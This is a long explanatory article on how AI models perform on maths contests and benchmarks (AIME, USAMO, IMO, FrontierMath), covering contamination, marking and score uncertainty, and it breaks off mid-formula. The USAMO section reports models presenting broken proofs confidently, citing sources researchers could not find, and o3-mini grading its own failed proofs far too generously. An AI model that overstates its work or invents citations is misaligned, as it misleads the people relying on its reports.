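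AI researchers usually combine the two versions into one test of 30 questions. *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, a wiki page for contestants from Art of Problem Solving, says the range of possible answers makes guessing "almost futile". This is less true of guesses that extend a pattern, as with the regions of the circle, than of blind guesses.

### From 12% to saturation

AIME became the standard test for reasoning models when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that leading models were doing so well on GSM8K and MATH that those tests no longer distinguished between them. AIME was much harder, and a program could still mark it instantly. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. AIME scores are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because o1 reached 83%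 when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000.

Most of the later scores in the table come from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's results on AIME 2025, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports its result on AIME 2026. The score for GPT-5.2 comes from Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*.

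| Model | Release | Contest | Score (%) | Model older than the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | AIME 2024 | 12 | No |
| o1, early version | Announced September 2024 | AIME 2024 | 74 | No |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | AIME 2025 | 11.7 | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | AIME 2025 | 81.7 | Yes |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | Yes |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | AIME 2025 | 91.7 | No |
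| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AIME 2025 | 95 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | AIME 2025 | 99 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | AIME 2026 | 97 | No |

By April 2026 the test was saturated, because the best models scored too close to 100% for it to distinguish them. Vals AI's *AIME*, another independent leaderboard, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13% that month, and Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models.

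Most of the highest scores come from models released after the contest they took, so their training data could have included the questions. The rows marked "yes" provide cleaner evidence.

### Running the models before solutions spread

MathArena tests models soon after a contest takes place to guard against contamination. The team copies out the questions, checks them for errors and runs each model four times per question, using the settings its developer recommends. A program compares the final answers with the official ones. A language model also marks the answers, and a person decides if it disagrees with the program. The public leaderboard shows a warning beside any model released after the contest.

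The MAA held AIME I on February 6, 2025, and AIME II six days later. OpenAI's o3-mini, released on January 31, scored 86.7%, slightly above the 84.4% that Balunović and colleagues give for the top 1% of human contestants. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model also released in January, scored 70%. Both models came out before the contests, so they could not have learned the solutions from anything published afterward.

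GPT-4o also did about as well on the 2025 papers as on the 2024 ones, and o1 did better in 2025 than its early version had in 2024. The newsletter post *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) treats the first results, which covered only AIME I, as some reassurance about contamination.

Raw scores can hide contamination if the new papers are easier than the old ones, so Balunović and colleagues used human results to adjust for difficulty, which made the picture less reassuring. For example, if the top tenth of contestants got at least 60% in 2024 and at least 70% in 2025, a model that scored 70% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024, and a 2024 score of 75% would be suspicious. Most models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than expected. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, did nearly 60% better.

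The method assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people also makes it harder for models, which may not be true. But the same comparison on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) produced a much smaller discrepancy. HMMT is less famous, so developers are less likely to have trained on it, and contamination would explain the difference between the two contests well. Developers can also inflate a score without any leaked solutions, by choosing the model version that scores best on AIME 2024.

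For models released in spring 2025, the Stanford Math Tournament is a better test than AIME because its organizers had not yet published the questions when MathArena ran the models. o4-mini scored 88.7%, o3 87.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.9%, compared with 77% for the top 1% of human participants. These models therefore did not need leaked AIME questions to do well on a contest of the same general kind.

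### Old problems in new contests

Testing models soon after a contest doesn't rule out contamination if the questions were already online. Within days of AIME I, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos pointed out that some of its questions closely resembled problems already on the web. In *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) asked whether anyone can still write "completely new" contest problems.

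Balunović and colleagues followed this up using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web. They list 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions as having appeared online in similar form, including two that Papailiopoulos had reported. They found one such question among the 30 from HMMT.

The opening question of AIME I is the clearest case. Contestants had to add up all the bases $b$ greater than 9 in which the number written 97 is a multiple of the number written 17. In base $b$ those numbers are $9b+7$ and $b+7$, and someone had already asked on Quora when $b+7$ divides $9b+7$. Since

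$$9b+7 = 9(b+7)-56,$$

$b+7$ must divide 56, so the only possible values of $b$ above 9 are 21 and 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. A model that remembered a solution from Quora would have needed little further reasoning.

Question 6 is a looser match. It concerns an isosceles trapezoid with an area of 72 and a circle of radius 3 touching all four sides, and the answer is the sum of the squares of the two parallel sides. A problem on a tutoring website uses the same figure with an area of 510 and a radius of 10, and asks for the length of one side. Its answer is no use for question 6, but the same method works. Doubling the radius gives the height, and the height and area give the sum of the parallel sides. Solving question 6 this way would fit the template claim, but not the stored-solution claim.

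The eight questions are mostly easy, and Balunović and colleagues say that they do not affect the overall results. If o3-mini got all eight right, removing them would lower its score from 86.7% (26 out of 30) to 82% (18 out of 22). In the same worst case, o1 would fall from 82% to 75% and DeepSeek-R1 from 70% to 59%. The real changes are probably smaller, because a model that did this well on the rest would miss some of the eight or solve them without help.

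Having a similar problem online does not guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-4o solved an average of 3.5 of the 30 questions, less than half the number that had closely similar problems online.

### How much leakage a high score requires

Let $c$ be the share of questions that leaked into the training data, and $s$ the rate at which the model solves the rest. If it always solves a leaked question, its expected score is

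$$S = c+(1-c)s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{S-s}{1-s}.$$

A model that can solve only half of the clean questions needs $c = 0.4/0.5 = 80\%$, or 24 of the 30 AIME questions, to score 90%.

The stored-solution claim requires even more leakage, because if it is true, $s$ is practically zero and $c$ must equal the score. For o3-mini, 26 of the 30 questions would have to have been in the training data with their solutions. The search found eight, at least one of which had different numbers. A search can miss questions, particularly in books and on foreign-language websites, but this one would have to have missed 18, plus about 19 more on HMMT 2025, where o3-mini scored 67.5%. This is strong evidence against the stored-solution claim, even though some questions had leaked.

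The formula also shows why contamination is harder to detect in better models. Suppose a model solves 70% of clean questions and scores 85% on an old paper of equal difficulty. Half of the old paper must have leaked to produce that 15-point gap, because the model would have solved most of the leaked questions anyway. At a clean rate of 95%, leaking the entire paper would add only five points. A small gap between old and new contests is therefore good evidence that a strong model can solve new problems, but poor evidence that its developer kept the old ones out of its training data.

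### Thirty questions are a small sample

Chance also affects scores. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.8$ and $n=30$ this is about 7.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either way. A score of 80% is thus compatible with an underlying success rate from about 66% to 94%.

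MathArena's published intervals are narrower. The one for o3-mini is 6.1 points either way, which is what the formula gives for 120 independent answers, four to each question. Extra attempts at a question average out the model's inconsistency, and Balunović and colleagues confirmed with repeated runs that averages of four are fairly stable. But extra attempts don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions the setters happened to choose. For estimating how o3-mini would do on AIME papers in general, an interval of about 12 points either way is more realistic.

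So a lead of three percentage points on one AIME is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The 75-point gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on the same 30 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

### Harder questions with checkable answers

In August 2025 the MathArena team looked for recent contest problems that were still too hard for AI models. They collected 12, called Apex, that GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 had each failed in all four attempts. A late version of the list had 24 problems, but when the team checked more closely, they found that half had defects that made them unsolvable for the models. Anyone who collects problems that AI fails is likely to collect faulty ones as well as hard ones.

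The best score on Apex has since reached 80%, although its problems have been public since 2025 and later models may have trained on them. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* places contest problems on a single difficulty scale. GPT-5 was among the best public models at the time, and Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to a lack of reliability. Models scored above 95% on problems rated 5 or lower, and GPT-5 scored above 67% on those rated 6 or 7. Art of Problem Solving rates AIME questions from 3 to 6.

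Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all their contest tests because of saturation and contamination. They replaced them with ArXivMath, a monthly set of final-answer questions based on new research papers. A language model drafts each question from a paper, automated checks filter out questions whose answers are given away by earlier work, and a person reviews the rest. The models being tested can run calculations but have no internet access.

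The team made the test harder in August 2026 by favoring open questions that a new paper had just settled. Of that month's 57 questions, 25 came from papers that resolved an open problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on the August questions, 91.5% on September's and 90.4% on October's. These questions are much further from standard school problems than anything in AIME, so the scores make it hard to argue that AI can solve fresh problems only at high-school level.

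Dekoninck and colleagues also report that a model almost always does about equally well on editions from before and after its release, which they take as a sign that contamination is limited. However, the comparison would reveal little for a model as strong as GPT-6.1 Sol.

Guessing remains a worry. In August, GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, gave 13 wrong answers and labelled every one as a guess. It is good that the model labelled them, but some of its correct answers may have been guesses too.

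### Familiar types and unmarked arguments

AIME is much weaker evidence against the template claim. The contest covers the same areas of school mathematics every year, and developers can train a model on past papers by rewarding correct final answers. A model might therefore solve a new question using a well-practiced method. The experiments with altered problems test this possibility more directly.

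Some of AIME's difficulty also comes from routine calculation. Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, organizes a practice version of the contest. In *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report*, Chen (2025) writes that several editors found his version perhaps "too clean", because the popular problems needed one or two key ideas and then little calculation. He says the real AIME "requires a bit more grinding". Long calculations are hard for a teenager with three hours, but a model trained on them at enormous scale does them well.

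MathArena's results by subject partly fit this picture. Across all the models it tested and all its final-answer contests in 2025, average scores were 69% in number theory and 65% in algebra, but 56% in geometry and 49% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Balunović and colleagues say that geometry and combinatorics typically require more creativity. But the best models had largely overcome the weakness in combinatorics, where GPT-5 scored 91%, so a general inability to handle creative problems does not explain the averages well.

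GPT-5 scored 81% in geometry. Most of the models' correct solutions placed the figure on coordinate axes and worked through the algebra, where a human contestant might look for a neat construction. Using coordinates is legitimate, but it is a standard method that fits a great many geometry problems. On the AIME, a coordinate solution, an original construction and a pattern that the model never proved all earn the same credit if the final answer is right, so the MathArena team also had experts mark full proofs.

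## Olympiads marked on full proofs: from the 2025 USA olympiad to the 2026 International Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the proof contest that follows AIME, has six problems over two days. In March 2025, within hours of the release of that year's problems, researchers in Zurich and Sofia, some from the MathArena team, gave them to leading reasoning models. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

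Each model tried every problem four times and was told to include all the steps because human judges would mark the proof. The four judges had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each proof out of seven points.

The first six models tested on the 2025 USAMO all scored below 5%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 2 points out of 42. o3-mini averaged 0.9, although it had scored 86.7% on AIME a month earlier. Both contests were new when o3-mini took them, so leaked solutions can't explain much of the difference. The USAMO problems are harder, and a correct answer without an argument earns very little.

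Problem 5 shows how far apart the answer and the proof can be. Contestants had to find every positive whole number $k$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for all positive whole numbers $n$. Trying $n=2$ gives $(2+2^k)/3$, which is a whole number only if $k$ is even. So one line of arithmetic rules out every odd $k$ and suggests the right answer, all even numbers. The hard part is proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem.

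### How the proofs failed

The judges recorded the first error in each failed proof and sorted the errors into four types. Faulty logic was the most common. Claude 3.7, for example, proved something about one coefficient of a polynomial and then treated it as proved for all of them. Other proofs rested on an unjustified assumption, as when o3-mini took for granted that a point lay outside a circle. Some started from a hopeless strategy, which the judges called a failure of creativity. Errors in algebra or arithmetic were less of a problem, except for DeepSeek-R1.

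A model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy Problem 5 and then gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed final answer. In all four attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the researchers could not find.

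Problem 3 reveals more about retrieval. Alice chooses a rule for which pairs of cities get a road, Bob then places infinitely many cities, and Alice wins if the roads connect every city without crossing. Most models argued that Bob wins, but Alice has a winning strategy. The problem is related to Gabriel graphs, a known way of joining points in the plane. Greg Burnham, who writes about mathematics for Epoch AI, found this connection in the models' failed attempts. The models had retrieved the relevant topic but could not build the argument, roughly as the template claim predicts.

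Davis and Marcus conceded that many professional mathematicians would also struggle with these problems. They objected that the models never recognized their own failures and confidently presented broken proofs instead. When defenders suggested that better prompts would help, Davis and Marcus replied that the defenders needed to show it, and that students at an olympiad don't have to be told to think hard. One defender had posted a proof of Problem 2 by o3 and accused the researchers of faking their results. Davis and Marcus found that the o3 proof was also invalid.

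This was a fair criticism of the models of March 2025, though it concerns reliability more than novelty, since a system can be bad at checking its work on familiar problems too. There were also exceptions within weeks. In two later attempts at Problem 2, o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Models were no better at marking proofs written by models, including their own. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked them to mark the same proofs the human judges had marked. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the judges gave them 0.9, so it matters who marked the proofs in the results below.

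### Better scores within months

Petrov and colleagues later extended the test to 11 models. Seven stayed below 5%, but o4-mini reached 19%, o3 22%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% and a May version of DeepSeek-R1 30%. Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. According to the researchers, Gemini was the only one of the four higher-scoring models available before the problems became public, so its score is the least likely to be inflated by training on them. The judges also knew, or could have known, which models had written these later proofs.

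Problem 4 was the only geometry problem, and 9 of the 44 attempts at it were correct. All nine used long algebraic calculations rather than geometric insight. Petrov and colleagues found this concerning because such calculations rarely work on harder problems.

In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, had solved Problem 2. Epoch AI says xAI later reported that an internal run of Grok 4 Heavy had solved two of the harder problems. For the 2026 USAMO, LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 for MiniMax M3. MiniMax reported that score itself. Two AI judges did the marking, and the lower mark counted. AI judges may have improved since o3-mini, but this score is weaker evidence than one given by people.

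### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same format and roughly the same difficulty as the USAMO. Each country sends up to six students, who work alone for four and a half hours on each of two days, with three problems a day. Each problem is worth seven points, and a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one.

Google DeepMind's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 IMO, solving four of the six problems for 28 points. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

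In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, with language models that read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary English. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 completely and scored zero on Problem 6. Five human contestants had perfect scores.

Official IMO coordinators, who settle students' marks, graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Evan Chen, who has worked as a coordinator, explains on his blog, vEnhance, that coordinators first try the problem themselves and draft a marking scheme before they see any students' papers. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medalists mark each proof separately, as the Himalaya Times (2025) reported. OpenAI's marking was less independent, but both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

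Luong and Lockhart (2025) partly described Google's method in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel and could combine them before answering. Google had trained it by reinforcement learning on material that included theorem proving, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The model finished within the students' time limit.

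The hints and the collection of solutions are consistent with the skeptics' view that AI adapts what it has seen. But contestants also spend years studying old solutions, and the collection could not have included solutions to the new problems.

OpenAI disclosed less. Its researcher Alexander Wei said in the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The company also said it had not built the model specifically for the IMO. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people prepared the attempt in two months, using general reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Neither company said how much computing power its model used.

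Publicly available models did far worse. *MathArena* reports that none of those it tested reached 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the first round of tests, which covered models released before the contest. The MathArena team thought that many of the lost points came from fairly minor logical gaps and that models could soon improve.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

One objection to the gold medals concerns best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes $n$ solutions and submits only the best. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of five. By the pass@k formula, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is about 99.9%. If a person who knows the solution then picks out the correct proof, the model looks far more reliable than it is.

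Choosing the best of several attempts is different when the model does it, because recognizing a good solution is part of the skill. Students also abandon bad drafts before handing in a good one. In the MathArena team's own IMO tests, a model wrote 32 solutions and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human judges.

A lone correct proof has to win five rounds of such a tournament. If the model picks the correct proof over a wrong one 80% of the time, the proof's chance of winning all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%. With a 95% success rate per comparison, this rises to 77%. Generating many attempts therefore helps much less if the model can't identify a sound proof, which Davis and Marcus had said it couldn't do.

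The experimental models from Google and OpenAI submitted one solution per problem and, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), all five successful proofs were free of logical gaps. The models may have made many attempts before submitting, but unless someone with the solutions helped them, they also had to choose the right one. Burnham, who wrote the article, considers this reliability the real achievement of the 2025 result.

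Repeated attempts make no difference to the stored-solution claim, but they would matter in a comparison of resources. MathArena's tournament alone multiplied the computing per answer by between 10 and 100. A company that uses far more computing than that can't claim to have matched a student on equal terms, even within the same time limit.

### Results that outsiders could not repeat

Outsiders could not verify that the AI systems worked without human help. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but said its review did not cover the system, process or model behind them. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal rules governed AI entries in 2025, and that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem, whereas a company could withhold a poor result.

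The last point weakens any estimate of how often AI systems would have won gold in 2025, but not the evidence that two of them did.

Trying to repeat the result with a public model would better address the worry about hidden help. Burnham mentions a UCLA professor who reported a gold-medal score using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a harness, without further training. Burnham cautions that nobody had independently verified the score and that the professor had not preregistered the experiment. Still, the score is consistent with MathArena's finding that a public model did considerably better with more attempts.

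### Five manageable problems and one brutal one

Burnham accepted the scores and argued that they revealed little about new abilities. He relied partly on Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, which *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) explains. A 5 is very easy by IMO standards, a 25 is medium and a 50 is "brutal", a problem that perhaps fewer than five contestants would solve. This table gives the 2025 ratings and Burnham's assessment of each problem.

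| Problem | Field | Rating | What a human solution takes | What the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Following the obvious route | Took the same route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Analysis of many cases | Took the same route |
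| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Following the obvious route | Took the same route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and many steps | Failed |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. Since 2000, only the 2001 contest had also included five or more problems rated 25 or lower, and only two earlier problems, in 2007 and 2020, had been rated 50. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the results could not show how far the models had advanced. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, so by this scale the gold medals did not require solving harder problems than AI had solved before.

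Problem 3 shows what Burnham means by an obvious route. It concerns functions $f$ from the positive whole numbers to themselves such that $f(a)$ divides $b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all $a$ and $b$. The natural first step is to try simple values. Setting $b=a$ shows that $f(a)$ divides $a^a$, because it divides $f(a)^{f(a)}$. Trying prime numbers next shows that, unless $f(n)=n$ for every $n$, all values of $f$ are powers of 2. Some more work shows that $f(n)$ is at most $4n$, and an example shows that this bound can't be improved. The models' proofs took essentially this path.

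In Problem 6, contestants had to place rectangular tiles on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that each row and column had exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. A simple arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. No AI system earned even the point for an arrangement that achieves the minimum, and proving that no smaller number works is harder. OpenAI's model reported that it had no solution, which no model had done in the first USAMO test.

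The ratings are only Chen's opinion, and he calls them "a whole lot of nonsense" and tells readers not to take them seriously. They also measure difficulty for trained students, and Burnham had pointed out before the contest that different things are hard for people and AI systems. Problem 1, for example, had the lowest rating of the six, but no public model in MathArena's first round solved it.

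Before the contest, he gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, the positions normally reserved for the hardest problems. Two models then solved Problem 3, so they did better than he had expected. His later article makes the result look less surprising, which is reasonable because Problem 3 turned out to be unusually easy for its position.

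### Problem 1 worked through

The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) gives the full wording of Problem 1. For a whole number $n\ge 3$, the points $(a,b)$ with positive whole-number coordinates and $a+b\le n+1$ form a triangle with $n$ points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. If $n$ different lines together cover all the points, how many of those lines can be sunny?

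If $n$ is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has $3n-3$ points on its boundary, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. So $n$ such lines would cover at most $2n$ boundary points, which is less than $3n-3$ when $n$ is at least 4.

Removing the line along the side, together with the points on it, leaves a triangle with $n-1$ points on each side, covered by $n-1$ lines. The removed line wasn't sunny, so the number of sunny lines doesn't change. Repeating this reduces every case to $n=3$, with six points and three lines. Conversely, one can always enlarge the triangle by adding a line along a side.

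In the smallest case, three sunny lines work if they join $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$, $(1,2)$ to $(3,1)$, and $(1,3)$ to $(2,1)$. Arrangements with zero or one sunny line also exist, but none has exactly two, as zhangshaojia07 (2026) confirms by checking the possibilities in *Notes on IMO 2025*. The answer is therefore 0, 1 or 3 for every $n$.

Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, reduces the problem from $n$ to 3 in one sentence. A person can see that removing the outer row from a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle. Google's model used paragraphs of algebra for this reduction, and OpenAI's proof was logically similar. Removing the side $x=1$ algebraically requires replacing $a$ by $a-1$ and checking that the new coordinates satisfy $a+b\le n$ and that the shift leaves sunny lines sunny. The other two sides need their own checks.

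Burnham suspects that the models lack spatial intuition and compensated by reasoning for longer. That seems plausible, and it would also explain the algebraic proofs on the USAMO's geometry problem. But the models found the reduction, which was the main idea. Their proofs were clumsier than Chen's at a step he could treat as obvious, but this isn't good evidence that they had merely copied a method.

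The 2025 IMO is strong evidence against the stored-solution claim, since a model can't reach a gap-free proof of a new problem by guessing a number. It is a much weaker test of the template claim, because familiar approaches worked on most of the problems the models solved.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, with papers on July 15 and 16. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced soon afterwards that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

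Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, said that its model dots-note-3.0 entered through the official process. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit solutions to the IMO organizers for marking within a time limit and without human help. The evidence for this official mark is the company's own statement. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was the lightest of three related versions and that the company promised to release it openly. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia, but GMA News does not mention who marked it.

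Unofficial tests produced similar scores. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. He reported 42 points for each. Cline, which makes software for running coding agents, tested eight models and had the proofs marked blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold-medal boundary, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much.

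Solutions were online by July 17, the date of Evan Chen's notes on the contest, so a model tested later with web access could have looked them up. The official procedure guards against this better, but other people can repeat the unofficial tests with the same models, which nobody could do with the experimental systems of 2025.

### How hard the 2026 problems were

The medal boundaries suggest that the students found this contest hard. A gold medal required 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), compared with 35 the year before. The table shows which problems were difficult, combining the British results with official scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) for the teams in second and 57th place. Each team of six could earn 42 points per problem.

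| Problem | Second place | United Kingdom (equal eighth) | 57th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 5 | 38 | 41 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 11 | 1 |

One British student solved both Problem 3 and Problem 6, and nobody else on the team solved either. In the second-placed team, only two of the six students solved Problem 3 completely. These three teams aren't a random sample of the 117 countries, but their results leave little doubt that the 2026 contest had at least two hard problems, compared with one in 2025.

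### How original the 2026 problems were

In Problem 3, two players divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to $n$ points, then Xiang marks up to $n$ more, and they cut the stick at every mark. They take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Contestants had to find the greatest length that Liu can guarantee himself. Chen (2026) gives the answer in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*:

$$c_n=\frac{2^n}{2^{n+1}-1}.$$

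With one mark each, Liu should divide the stick in the ratio 1 to 2, which guarantees him two thirds of it. If he divided it in half, Xiang could cut a sliver off one half and leave him with barely more than half.

A common approach fails. In it, Xiang works through the longest pieces, at each step either halving one or cutting it to match another. Chen gives a counterexample, a stick already in five pieces for which every sequence of such choices leaves Liu too far ahead.

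In the approach that works, Xiang looks for two groups of Liu's pieces that have nearly equal total lengths and share no piece. He lays the groups side by side and cuts each wherever the other has a cut, so that the pieces match in pairs. He halves every piece outside the two groups. The players then split the equal pairs between them, and Liu's lead is at most the difference between the two groups' total lengths.

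Xiang can always make that difference at most $1/(2^{n+1}-1)$. Liu's $n+1$ pieces form $2^{n+1}$ possible groups, counting the empty one, and all their totals lie between 0 and 1, so two of the totals must be at least that close. Xiang can remove any pieces the two groups share from both without changing the difference. This bounds Liu's lead, and hence limits his length to $c_n$. Liu's best division is in the ratio $1:2:4:\cdots:2^n$, because the totals of any two different groups then differ by at least the smallest piece. Proving that Xiang can't do better with some other kind of cutting requires a separate argument.

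The counting step uses the pigeonhole principle, which every olympiad student knows, and Chen calls it standard. Thinking of the matched cuts is much less routine. In the second half of the proof, Chen's main claim has a straightforward proof by induction, a method that proves each case from the one before, but only if one states the claim for every possible division of the stick and not just for Liu's best one.

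Problem 6 was even less of a standard exercise. A sequence starts with a whole number greater than 1, and each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Contestants had to prove that the gaps between terms follow a repeating pattern from the start. For example, the sequence starting from 15 goes 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45 and so on. These are the numbers from 15 upward that are divisible by at least two of 2, 3 and 5, so the gaps repeat each time the terms increase by 30.

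The hard part is showing that only finitely many primes matter. Chen calls a prime large if it exceeds the square of the first term. If a term is divisible by a large prime, he replaces that prime with a power of a small one and shows that a smaller number, already in the sequence, serves the same purpose. Some of the official coordinators had tried to prove a more general statement that ignores the order of the whole numbers, but that statement was false. They had time to prepare for marking the problem and were still misled, so it is hard to dismiss as routine.

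### Whether 2026 filled the gap

The 2026 scores provide much of the evidence on difficulty that was missing in 2025. The systems solved two problems that most members of a strong national team failed to solve, and a natural strategy fails on one of them. This is considerably better evidence against the template claim than the five problems solved in 2025.

The scores don't show how creative the solutions were. AlphaProof's proof of the hardest problem it solved in 2024 was a tedious case-by-case analysis that applied the given equation over and over, unlike any of the seven solutions the organizers had prepared. Burnham had argued that one must read the proofs to tell this kind of success from a new idea. A model would have received seven points on Problem 3 whether it found the matched cuts or reached the same bound by a long calculation.

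Even elegant solutions might not refute the recombination claim, because Chen's solutions to Problems 3 and 6 use the pigeonhole principle, induction, and elementary facts about graphs and primes. The students who got full marks also had to combine familiar tools in a way they hadn't seen before, since IMO problems aren't supposed to require obscure knowledge. The contest is thus a good test of whether a model can find such a combination within hours. But research problems can take months or years, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt (quoted in Willison, 2025), and there is no guarantee that a short combination exists for them.

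## FrontierMath: secret problems with checkable answers

An olympiad covers mathematics that a well-trained teenager can do in a few hours, and experts have to mark the proofs. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to test mathematics far beyond school level without human markers. Mathematicians write new problems, Epoch AI keeps almost all of them secret, and a program checks the final answers.

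The current version has 338 problems, 12 of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works and submits its answer as a short Python function. A program runs the function and gives one point for the right value and zero otherwise. The model is told to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

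The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions. A model that guesses at random therefore scores about zero, as Epoch AI notes in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory questions students meet early in a doctorate. Tier 4 followed in 2025. Most of its contributors were professors and postdocs, who spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

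### A sample problem

*Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath* reproduces ten of the published problems. One of them asks how many points the curve

$$x^3y+y^3z+z^3x=0$$

has over the field with $5^{18}$ elements. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A point is a triple $(x,y,z)$, not all zero, that satisfies the equation, and two triples count as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. This field has almost four trillion elements, far too many for a program to try them all in the 30 seconds that each run may take.

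Over the smaller fields with 5, 25, 125, 625 and 3,125 elements, the curve has 6, 26, 126, 626 and 3,126 points, always one more than the number of elements. A solver who extends this pattern to the field with $5^{18}$ elements will answer $5^{18}+1$, which is too small by more than 11 million.

A theorem that André Weil proved in the 1940s explains where the pattern breaks. For this curve there are six complex numbers $\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_6$ such that the number of points over the field with $5^k$ elements is

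$$N_k = 5^k+1-(\alpha_1^k+\cdots+\alpha_6^k)$$

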